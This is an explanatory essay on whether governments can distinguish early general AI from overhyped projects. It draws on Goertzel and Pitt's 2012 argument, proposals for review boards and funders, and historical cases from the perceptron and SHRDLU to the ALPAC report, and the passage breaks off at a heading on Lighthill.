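# Can governments tell early general AI from overhyped AI projects?

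## What would an early general intelligence be, and why would a government need to recognise one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do or learn a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a small family of tasks. A regulator may want to supervise research that could lead to AGI, and a public funder may want to fund it, or a safe version of it. Both would have to recognise an AGI project early, while the system still falls well short of human ability and many other developers advertise their projects in similar terms. In 2012 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued that nobody had a rigorous test for this.

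Spellcheckers and mail-sorting machines are narrow AI. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) gives both as examples of work that poses no threat to humanity. Narrow AI can still be powerful at its one task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing but play chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained that an AGI would cope with a very wide range of situations in the way that Deep Blue coped with any position on a chessboard.

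An AGI would resemble a capable new employee. It could work in the accounts department in March and the warehouse in June, learning both jobs without anyone rebuilding it. Definitions vary in how much they require. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI as systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have the stated goal of building them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of ideas for dealing with AGI, also requires that the range include domains new to the machine. This requirement makes a system harder to examine, because an examiner cannot list unfamiliar tasks in advance as easily as familiar ones.

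Goertzel and Pitt use the term proto-AGI for a system that represents dramatic partial progress toward human-level AGI. Such a system is more general than a spellchecker but less general than a human employee. For example, a telephone company might build a chatbot to answer questions about bills, then find that it can learn the work of the returns desk from a manual, and then the staff rota, though it loses track of any job that lasts more than an hour. It could be an unusually good chatbot or an early AGI, and nobody could tell which from the company's accounts.

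Anyone trying to settle such a case will use measurements such as benchmarks, hidden tests and training compute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance a thousand chemistry questions with a mark for each right answer, on which developers compare their systems. A hidden test is one whose items the examiners keep from the developer until they examine the system, so that the developer cannot prepare the system for them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a system. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute is an input to a system and is far easier to measure than the system's abilities, which is why *Ninety-five theses on AI*, an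 essay on AI policy, calls it an imperfect but robust proxy for ability and some laws rely on it.

### The argument of 2012

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a paper on how to make AGI well disposed toward people, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also ask whether governments might forbid AGI research. They conclude that governments will not, partly because a government could not say what it was forbidding.

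They start from their own profession's lack of a clear border between narrow AI and AGI. They ask at precisely what level of intelligence a legislator would ban a conversational search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. Other writers also expect a blurred line. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, foresees a messy series of small improvements that gradually wear away the difference, and Sotala and Yampolskiy say in a footnote that they divide AI into two classes only for simplicity. Some cases remain clear, since no plausible way of drawing the line would make a spellchecker an AGI. But proto-AGI is by definition near the border, so the lack of a clear line is a problem in exactly the cases where the regulator needs help.

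Early AGI would arrive inside useful products. Goertzel and Pitt find it absurd to imagine the United States government forcing people back from modern search engines to the AltaVista of 1997 because language processing is a step toward powerful AGI. Wall Street would not give up its trading programs, and even if a law forbade them, it would be hard to stop a programmer at a hedge fund from replacing the approved statistical code with something cleverer. Goertzel and Pitt were themselves building OpenCog, an open-source system aimed explicitly at AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and some had been developed largely for that use. An inspector who read such a module's code could not tell from it whether the module belonged to an AGI project or a narrow AI project.

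Goertzel and Pitt's remaining premise is that a workshop of a dozen AGI experts, held largely to devise tests, reached no definitive conclusion. From this and their other premises, they infer that no rule for telling narrow AI from proto-AGI is "sufficiently clear to be enshrined in government policy".

One inconclusive meeting is evidence that the problem was hard at the time, but not that it is insoluble. The conclusion concerns bans. It also applies to funding, though less strongly, since a grant programme reserved for proto-AGI would need the same dividing line as a ban. A ban has to hold up against companies that pay lawyers to find loopholes, whereas a grant committee can use its judgement and often be wrong without the whole scheme collapsing.

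Goertzel and Pitt believed in a clear qualitative difference between narrow AI and AGI, but doubted that they could turn it into a rigorous test. These views are compatible. Most people think adults are more mature than children, but no legislature has found a test for maturity, so the law uses age instead. Goertzel and Pitt also had a stake in the matter, because they were building what a ban would have stopped. The last of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, on the theory that progress would be slower, and so easier to keep up with, while computers and programming tools were still primitive. Their stake is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

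### The AGI Sputnik

A government might hope to avoid the problem by waiting until the arrival of AGI is obvious. Goertzel and Pitt call such a moment an "AGI Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957. They define it as a technical achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term.

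Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban would fail both before and after such a moment. Before it, a government would be suppressing profitable products because of a speculative danger that it could not define, and its rivals would speed up their own work to take the business. Afterwards, everyone would see the technology's value. Some nations might forbid the research, but others would continue, and the engineers would finish before the diplomats reached an agreement. Monitoring would also be hard, because most programming projects, unlike nuclear tests, cannot be observed from abroad. A ban that half the world ignored might be worse than none, because it would move the work to the states least concerned with ethics. They do cite nuclear power as a technology that governments slowed, but in that case everyone knew what the restrictions covered, the technology belonged to a single industry and the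 risks were immediate.

The one exception they allow is that nations might have time to agree on treaties if the Sputnik moment turned out to be largely illusory, because severe technical obstacles stood between it and full AGI. On this view, an alarmed world could act in time only if the alarm was premature.

The definition has a further weakness for a government that hopes to use it as a signal. An event counts as an AGI Sputnik if it leads the public and policymakers to believe AGI is near, even if they are wrong. A sufficiently impressive staged demonstration might have the same effect on a cabinet as a real advance. Waiting for the obvious moment therefore only postpones the problem of recognising early general AI.

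### Who needed the distinction

By the time Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey, a fair number of scholars had proposed that governments respond to AGI, and most of the proposals required someone to identify AGI projects within AI research.

The need to tell the two apart is plainest in the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, modelled on the institutional review boards that have overseen university research on human subjects since the 1970s. A team of experts would read each AI research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to a full AGI. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions ranging from supervision to limits on funding to a complete ban. The boards would therefore have to start by making a distinction for which Goertzel and Pitt could find no rule. A later proposal, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research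 Review Committee* (2019), was modelled mainly on the committees that review biological safety in laboratories, and borrowed features from those for human subjects and animals. The medical analogy is weaker than it looks, because an AI board of this kind would have to predict where a line of research will lead in ten years, whereas a hospital's board judges whether a procedure will hurt the people who undergo it.

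Other schemes in the survey would give the decision to a federal or international body. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson, 2013) proposed a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the treaty, a body of experts would determine whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern". If so, member states would have to regulate the research or even temporarily prohibit it. This requires less than defining AGI, because the experts need only agree on how worried to be, though they would still need grounds for the worry.

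In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) argued that governments should fund safe AGI instead of restricting the dangerous kind. He acknowledged that government could not issue clear requirements for a "friendly AI" project, or define the finished product clearly enough to offer a prize for it. He therefore recommended that panels of computer and cognitive scientists review proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does for medical research. This is a sensible approach when there is no clear rule, but it conflicts with another argument in the same essay. McGinnis opposed an oath to renounce dangerous AI research because scientists would struggle to keep it, since they cannot easily predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run. If so, scientists on his panels would have the same difficulty when judging proposals.

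The computer scientist Shane Legg, also in the survey, suggested a funder that behaves like a venture capitalist, backing promising teams working on safe AGI and cutting off those that make no significant progress. Kaushal and Nolan, whose 2015 proposal appears in LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, wanted the government to fund AGI projects that met particular criteria, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A government spending that much would need good criteria for choosing projects.

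Sotala and Yampolskiy report this objection in their discussion of mass surveillance. A state that watched every laboratory would still have no clear way to define what it was looking for. They still generally favour regulation, because an arms race over AGI seems to them among the worst possible outcomes, but they leave open which form of regulation would work.

Governments still have reason to recognise an early general intelligence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how proposals to license AI models and classify AI research would fare under the United States Constitution. Either scheme would require an official to decide which work it covers. Governments also commission expert judgement on a scale that nobody attempted in 2012. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), an assessment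 of general-purpose AI, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a member of its advisory panel. The report warns of an "evaluation gap", and a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* states that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

### Honest, general, promising

People who ask whether an AGI project is genuine usually mix up three questions. The first is whether the demonstration is honest, with no hidden human operator or answers prepared beforehand. The second is whether the ability shown is general, extending to a broad range of tasks. The third is whether the approach is promising, meaning that it will lead to further advances.

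Suppose a small company invites a ministry to see its "general reasoning engine", which answers letters to a city's parking office. The visitors bring their own letters, and the engine finds the relevant bylaw and drafts correct replies. An inspector confirms that nobody is typing in the next room, and the demonstration is honest. Then someone hands over a letter about a library fine and the engine produces nonsense, because its makers wrote its rules by hand, one bylaw at a time, and only for parking. The ability is not general, and the method is not promising either, since the rules for libraries would take as long to write as those for parking did and would make the rules for housing no easier to write. An official could truthfully report that the system was "genuine", and the minister might well wrongly conclude that it was an early general intelligence.

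The answers to these questions can differ in other ways too. A narrow program may use a technique that later proves to work almost everywhere, while a fairly broad one may already have reached the limit of its method. A team with a sound idea may also fake a demonstration because it is running out of money.

Honesty, generality and promise also call for different evidence. An inspector with access to the machine can settle the question of honesty within a week. Judging generality takes a wide range of tests and some agreement about what to include in them, and judging promise requires a forecast. Goertzel and Pitt combine generality and promise when they ask how to recognise a system with "sufficient general intelligence to count as part of the path" to dangerous AGI. How general a system is now is a fact about the system, but whether it is on the path also depends on the route to AGI, which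 nobody yet knows. Their term proto-AGI has the same problem, since it implies partial progress along that route. This seems to be the most basic reason why the test they wanted is hard to write, and better tests of present ability would not remove it.

### Two ways of being wrong

A government that has to judge without a test can mistake an overhyped project for proto-AGI (a false alarm) or fail to recognise real proto-AGI (a miss).

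A false alarm leads a regulator to restrict harmless and useful work. Goertzel and Pitt stress how much of the economy already depended on narrow AI, and McGinnis fears that mistaken perceptions of risk will block good inventions before anyone benefits from them. A miss leaves a dangerous project unsupervised. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare the stakes with those of asteroid impacts. People consider preventing impacts worth studying, although the chance that one will threaten civilisation in the next hundred years is below 0.1 percent even on a pessimistic estimate. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI is considerably more likely to arrive in that period.

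A funder who mistakes an overhyped project for early general AI loses the grant and the years spent on it. If a funder overlooks a good project, it dies or finds another backer, who may care less about safety. McGinnis would count that a serious loss, because he hoped that a friendly AI with a head start would help guard against unfriendly AI.

Let *p* be the probability that a project is proto-AGI, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* if the regulator raises the alarm and *pM* if it ignores the project, so raising the alarm does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator should act on any probability above 1 percent.

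Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 projects in 1,000 are proto-AGI and that a remarkably good panel of experts has a 95 percent chance of judging any given project correctly. The panel will probably catch both of the real ones, but it will also flag about 50 of the other 998, so a flagged project has roughly a 4 percent chance of being proto-AGI. That is high enough for a regulator who only wants the developers to report on their work. If the regulator means to ban the work instead, a false alarm does much more harm. If a miss is then only nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting rises to 10 percent, and the panel's verdict no longer justifies a ban. A funder with money for 5 of the 52 flagged projects, and no better way of choosing among them, has less than one chance in five of backing a real one.

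## Which claims of near-human machine intelligence failed, and why were they believed?

Since the 1950s, AI researchers, companies and newspapers have announced machines with near-human intelligence or promised them within a few years. In seven well-known cases between 1957 and 2017, the machine could do far less than people came to believe. In an eighth, from 2025, a company has shown very little to support its large claims. Few of these cases involved lies. Usually the machine really did what its audience saw it do, and the audience concluded that it could do much more.

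### The perceptron and the General Problem Solver

In the summer of 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine meant to learn to recognise shapes by adjusting a network of artificial nerve cells. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine able to perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recalls the *New York Times* headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The newspaper also reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

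At the time, Rosenblatt had a theory, a set of computer simulations and a design. In the design, light sensors connect at random to a few hundred "association units". Half of these units count toward the answer "1" and half toward "0", and the side with the stronger total signal wins. Active units on the winning side then gain strength faster than the others. An experimenter shows the machine a hundred squares while forcing the answer "1", and a hundred circles while forcing "0". A new square then tends to activate the units that earlier squares strengthened, so "1" usually wins. Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units on each side, the machine would be right 92 percent of the time on shapes from its training and 85 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Simulations on an IBM 704 computer agreed with the main predictions.

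This was a real result, since the machine generalised from examples, but somebody had to supply the right answers. Rosenblatt had not yet built the hoped-for machine that needed no human training. He admitted later in the same article that without an experimenter, his version at the time eventually gave the same answer to every input.

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in 1957, inspired bolder forecasts. The program compared the current state of a problem with the desired state, looked for an operation that would reduce a difference between them, and repeated this until no difference remained. It could solve logic exercises and puzzles once a person had translated each one into its notation and listed the permitted operations. Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem,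 and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. None of this had happened by 1967, and the chess forecast came true only in 1997.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attributed the field's confidence in such forecasts to early successes with simple tasks and a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. Anyone who holds that belief will see a program that solves a small puzzle as a first step toward one that can run a company. Dreyfus later called this the first-step fallacy and compared it to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

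Dreyfus was right about Simon's forecasts, but he wrote as if AI would soon stop advancing. Early progress may still lead toward a goal even if it doesn't guarantee reaching it. Dreyfus had noted that no computer could play decent chess, and a program called Mac Hack then beat him at it, to the pleasure of AI's supporters. The profession did not weigh his case calmly. Simon called his paper garbage, and Dreyfus remembered that AI colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dared not be seen having lunch with him. Because of this hostility, an official who asked the leading AI experts about Dreyfus, their leading critic, would have learned mainly that they disliked him.

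### Machines that let the audience do the work

In the mid-1960s, the AI researcher Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychiatrist. He wanted to know how a program could convince people that it was holding an intelligent conversation while analysing their words as little as possible. The computer scientist Winograd explained the method in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974). When someone types "I am" followed by anything, ELIZA asks how long they have been whatever came next. This produces a sympathetic question in response to "I am very lonely", but it also turns "I am therefore I think" into "How long have you been therefore you think". Any sentence containing the word "mother", even one about a prince and a queen, can prompt ELIZA to ask for more about the person's family.

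Weizenbaum made no false claim in ELIZA's case, and the overestimate came entirely from users. A psychiatrist's remarks often seem unconnected with what the patient has just said, and patients assume there is a hidden reason for them. Users assumed the same of ELIZA's replies. Winograd concluded that a good reply is weak evidence of understanding, because a special-purpose trick may have produced it.

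Others later used the same weakness to win contests and publicity. In June 2014 the organisers of a competition at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. A third of the judges had taken it for a human in five-minute conversations. The program played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine writing in a foreign language, so judges could attribute its ignorance and odd changes of subject to his age or his English. Critics pointed this out within days. The rules allowed the disguise, and the fault lay mostly with the announcement, which treated five minutes of successful evasion as a milestone in machine thought.

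The robot Sophia, made by Hanson Robotics, had an expressive rubber face, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia declared it a citizen. At public events it spoke largely from scripts, and it used chatbot software for freer conversation. The company's chief scientist was then Ben Goertzel, co-author of the 2012 argument that nobody can rigorously tell proto-AGI from narrow AI. Goertzel said openly that Sophia was not an AGI, but also that a smiling robot face made people feel AGI might be near, which a lecture on probabilistic logic would not. This was showmanship, and an official who met the robot on a stage would not have heard Goertzel's disclaimer.

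### SHRDLU and its blocks

ELIZA's users mostly imagined its intelligence. Failures are more instructive when the machine had a real and impressive ability. The best example is SHRDLU, which Winograd built at MIT around 1970. The program conversed in typed English about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, shown on a screen, and moved the objects with a simulated arm.

Winograd's published dialogue with SHRDLU is still striking. Told to pick up a big red block, the program first moved the green block that was on top of it. Told to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which of the three was meant. A few lines later it accepted the same phrase, because one pyramid had just come up in conversation. Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid and asked whether there were any. SHRDLU said there were none, then built one when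 told to. When he asked why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, it answered that it could not explain a non-existent event. ELIZA, by contrast, would have handled talk of steeples and nonsense in the same way.

The program stored its knowledge of the scene as a list of simple facts, such as that B1 is a block, is red and supports B2. Its knowledge of actions was a set of procedures that called one another. To clear the top of an object, a procedure removed anything resting on it, checked again until nothing was left, and then recorded that the top was clear. To grasp a block while holding another, the program first had to put down the one in its hand, which required finding a place on the table and moving the hand. It kept a record of which goal led to which.

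That record explains the most human-looking part of the dialogue. Winograd asked why the program had picked up a certain pyramid, then asked why after each answer. Each answer gave the next goal up the list: to get rid of the pyramid, to clear off the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build the stack. When no higher goal remained, the program answered "because you asked me to". It was accurately reporting its own records, which was more than a trick but far short of having a mind. Readers can easily mistake this for self-knowledge.

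SHRDLU turned English phrases into small programs of the same sort. "A red cube which supports a pyramid" became a series of checks: find a block, make sure it is red and has equal sides, find a pyramid, make sure the block supports it. If a check failed, the program went back to its last choice and tried another object. SHRDLU used grammar and meaning together during this translation. Given "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", it first read "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description of one object, looked for that object in the scene, found none and parsed the sentence differently.

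All this depended on the world being small. SHRDLU had a complete list of every object's colour, shape, size and position, so it could correct Winograd when he miscounted the blocks beside the box. No program could have such a list for a kitchen. A person who knew what the world contained also wrote every definition. Winograd had to account for "pick up" meaning "raise" when applied to one block but "put away" when applied to a whole set of toys, and a larger world would have needed an enormous number of such distinctions.

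Winograd illustrated the extent of the difficulty with a sentence unrelated to blocks, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if the speaker has asked for furniture polish. A listener can't work this out from grammar alone and must also know what tools can mend, what Coke does to varnish and why people mention accidents. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules touched only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge. SHRDLU also could not handle hypothetical statements.

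Winograd, the program's author, revealed the gap himself in 1974, in lectures about its design. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled that he had worked through the demonstration dialogue very carefully, line by line. A visitor who typed a different question had only some chance of getting an answer, though the chance was better if the question resembled one in the dialogue. Nobody had tried to make the program usable by strangers, because the pressure at the time was to produce something one could demonstrate. *SHRDLU resurrection*, a collection of memories and software, adds a detail from Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student.

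In the rush before his thesis defence, Winograd patched the running program directly and never copied the changes back into its source code. His colleagues kept using that one working copy as changes to the computer's operating system gradually broke it.

Calling this fraud, or even carelessness by the standards of a doctoral thesis, would be unfair. Winograd never said he had built a general intelligence. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an essay on why the field was so confident, points out that the mistake was not obvious at the time. An honest inspector would have made it too, because SHRDLU would have answered enough new sentences about blocks well to prove that its ability was real. Only moving the program from blocks to a different world, such as bottles, would have shown how narrow that ability was.

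### Names that promise too much

The labels inside such programs made the mistake easier. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher McDermott (1976) mocked his field's use of the "wishful mnemonic". A programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and then everyone, including the programmer, takes the name as evidence of what the procedure does. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. He admitted to the same mistakes, according to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

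The test works on SHRDLU. Replacing the word SUPPORT with G0034 throughout the program doesn't change how it moves the blocks, but the new name no longer suggests that the program knows what it means for a shelf to support books or a father to support a family.

IBM provided a larger example in November 2009, when it announced a brain simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. Modha (2009), who led the work, reported about a billion model nerve cells and 10 trillion connections, running on 147,456 processors 100 to 1,000 times slower than a real brain. The simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. Within days, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran a rival project called Blue Brain, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and copied reporters, calling the announcement a scam and an "outright deception of the public". He objected that the model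 cells were mere points, without branches or detailed chemistry (The Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009). He added that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points (eWeek, *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*).

Markram was right that the simulation was nowhere near a cat, but the charge of deceit was unfounded. On the day of the announcement, Modha wrote that the rat-scale simulation does not sniff cheese and the cat-scale one does not chase the rat. He also corrected every journalist who spoke of a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). "Cat-scale" accurately described the number of parts. Like training compute, it measured a system's size rather than its abilities, but people who heard "cat" thought of what cats do.

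Markram, the accuser, had himself promised earlier that year to simulate a human brain within ten years, a deadline he missed. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, observes that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that Markram's Blue Brain project also lacked a well-defined criterion of success. Nobody had yet simulated the whole nervous system of a roundworm, which has about 300 nerve cells. A government that had asked each man about the other's project would have received expert and largely correct criticism of both.

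On 8 December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company whose founders had worked at Google, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company wrote its own standard for AGI and decided for itself that it had met it. The standard required a system to teach itself new skills in unfamiliar domains without prepared data or human help, to do so safely and reliably, and to use no more energy than a person learning the same skill. These conditions are demanding, and an outsider could test at least the first and the last. The press release says that robots acquired new skills without supervision, but it does not identify the skills, give scores or energy figures, or name an outside examiner.

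In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) interviewed the chief executive and found the company's claim to have an "AGI-capable" model credible. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* reports that most people ignored the claim and that there had been no live demonstration at a major conference. No independent test seems to have followed, so the claim has been neither proven nor refuted. Almost no result could refute it, because "AGI-capable" is vague enough to cover a model that cannot do something today but might be able to later.

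### Warning signs, but no failure rate

In the eighteenth century, Wolfgang von Kempelen misled audiences with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden in its cabinet. This is the crudest way to mislead an audience, and none of the eight cases needed it, although Sophia's scripts came close.

| Case | What misled people | Deceit or sincere error | A check that would have helped |
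|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | Extrapolation from a first success | Sincere overestimate | Train it without supplying the answers |
| General Problem Solver, 1957 | Extrapolation, a restricted setting | Sincere overestimate | Give it a problem in plain English |
| ELIZA, mid-1960s | The audience's own projection | No false claim by its maker | Type nonsense after "I am" |
| SHRDLU, about 1970 | A restricted setting, a hand-picked dialogue, suggestive names | Sincere | Let a stranger type, then change the world |
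| "Cat-scale" simulation, 2009 | A suggestive name | Accurate but easily misread | Ask which behaviour of a cat it reproduces |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Projection, with a disguise to encourage it | Permitted trick, inflated announcement | Talk for an hour, without the disguise |
| Sophia, 2017 | Scripts and a human face | Showmanship | Ask questions that nobody has seen beforehand |
| Integral AI, 2025 | A suggestive name, a self-made standard | Unknown | Let outsiders choose the skills and measure the energy |

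Most of these checks are inexpensive, and an official could require them without deciding what intelligence is. They help show whether a demonstration is honest and whether the ability is general.

This section covers only claims that disappointed, so it can't be used to estimate whether one in ten claims of near-human machine intelligence fails or nine in ten. Warning signs in a claim also don't mean that the whole line of research is wrong. Rosenblatt extrapolated a long way from a first success with the perceptron, but its approach still turned out to be the right one.

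### The dismissal and return of neural networks

The perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The simplest example is "exclusive or", the task of answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

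Suppose a single unit must output yes only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and outputs yes when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. With one input on, the output must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then their sum also exceeds *t*, so the unit wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights gives the right output in every case.

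Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One middle unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output unit turns on when only the first of these is active. Rosenblatt's machine had a middle layer, but its wiring was random and training did not change it. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine could not determine whether the number of lit points on its retina was odd or even unless at least one middle unit was connected to every point. They also judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", but this was an intuition rather than a proven result, and it was wrong.

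The field lacked a good way to train the middle layers. In the 1980s researchers popularised back-propagation, which compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each connection would reduce the error. Interest in neural networks revived, and with far more data and computing power they became the basis of today's leading AI systems.

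Historians disagree about why the interval was so long. The usual account was that *Perceptrons* had shown the approach to be hopeless. Olazaran, in *Social Studies of Science*, argues that this reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of Simon and Winograd, which had gained authority and research money. Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, that the standard history gave him a part in a fairy tale. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues instead that networks of useful size needed far more silicon than anyone could afford, so having back-propagation twenty years earlier would have changed little.

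If the hardware explanation is even half right, a funder who backed neural networks in 1970 would have been correct but still had nothing to show for it by 1980. That makes it very hard to judge an approach's promise from its results. People who called the 1958 perceptron overhyped were right about the machine, but those who went on to dismiss neural networks overlooked the ancestor of the systems that governments now want to regulate.

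### The AI effect

People can also miss progress by changing their minds about what counts as intelligence. Chess, speech recognition and reading printed text all once seemed to require it, but people came to see them as ordinary engineering after machines mastered them. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an odd paradox, and a popular saying defines AI as whatever machines have not done yet. After Deep Blue's victory, for example, critics said it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves.

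People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, partly from bias and partly for sound reasons. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people may be trying to keep a special role for human beings. But in 1957 it was natural to think that only a machine with broad intelligence could become chess champion, so a victory would have been strong evidence of it. Deep Blue showed that a machine that could only play chess could also win. After that, a narrow machine was about as likely to win as a general one, so winning was no longer evidence of generality.

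The bias is to downgrade an achievement merely because someone can now explain it. A system that learns bookkeeping, warehouse work and staff scheduling has learned three jobs, even if an engineer can describe how it works. Experts are especially prone to this bias because they can explain the systems. A government could guard against it by listing in advance which achievements would count, but the list would have to be good. If officials had written one in 1957 with Simon's help, it would have included chess, and forty years later they would have had to classify Deep Blue as an early general intelligence.

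## How well have governments judged the AI research they paid for?

Governments started paying for AI research in the 1950s and soon began to ask whether they had wasted the money. The best-known assessments cover American machine translation, British AI in the early 1970s, Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the European Union's Human Brain Project. Officials and their advisers mostly judged existing machines well but were much worse at predicting where an approach would lead, as were many of the experts who disagreed with them.

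### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of only 250 words, and its makers had chosen the 49 sentences it translated, but newspapers called it a robot brain. The American military and intelligence services badly wanted to read Soviet science, and over the next decade the government spent about $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects.

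In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were funding machine translation research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. The members included linguists, a psychologist and computer scientists, and some had worked on machine translation.

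The strength of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is that it deals largely with prices. At the Air Force's translation centre, people corrected rough computer translations at a cost of about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Contract translators charged $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent work out to specialists at home, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its text better. The Air Force also took an average of 109 days per document. In a reading test on physics papers, people given the uncorrected computer output read 21 percent more slowly than people given a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

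The committee also printed four recent systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The committee set these beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal". The 1954 sentences were much easier to read because they were short and hand-picked, whereas nobody had written the biology article with a computer in mind. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging", a description that would also have fitted SHRDLU's conversations about blocks a few years later.

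The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of it. It still wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science, without judging it by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. It also wanted work on making translation faster and cheaper, starting with practical ways to evaluate translations, because the government had no reliable measure of their quality. Pierce later suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the scientific part, spread over four or five centres. He wrote this because colleagues feared that people who read only the report would stop the research altogether.

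They had reason to worry, since Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, found only a few American institutions with machine translation projects, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. According to the translation company Pangeanic, some work did continue, for example at Wayne State University. Hutchins (1996) explains that most of the funded research on language processing at the time was devoted to full-scale machine translation, so a bad verdict on machine translation hurt the whole field of language processing.

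The committee's verdict on the machines of 1964 still looks right, and another laboratory could have checked it by repeating the reading tests. Its forecast was also more careful than its reputation suggests, because the committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out. It quoted Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but thought that nobody yet had the basic knowledge it required. He was right, and good machine translation came decades later, from programs that learned from enormous collections of translated text. Steadier funding probably would not have brought it sooner, because these programs needed computers and digital text that did not exist in 1966.

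### Lighthill's three categories

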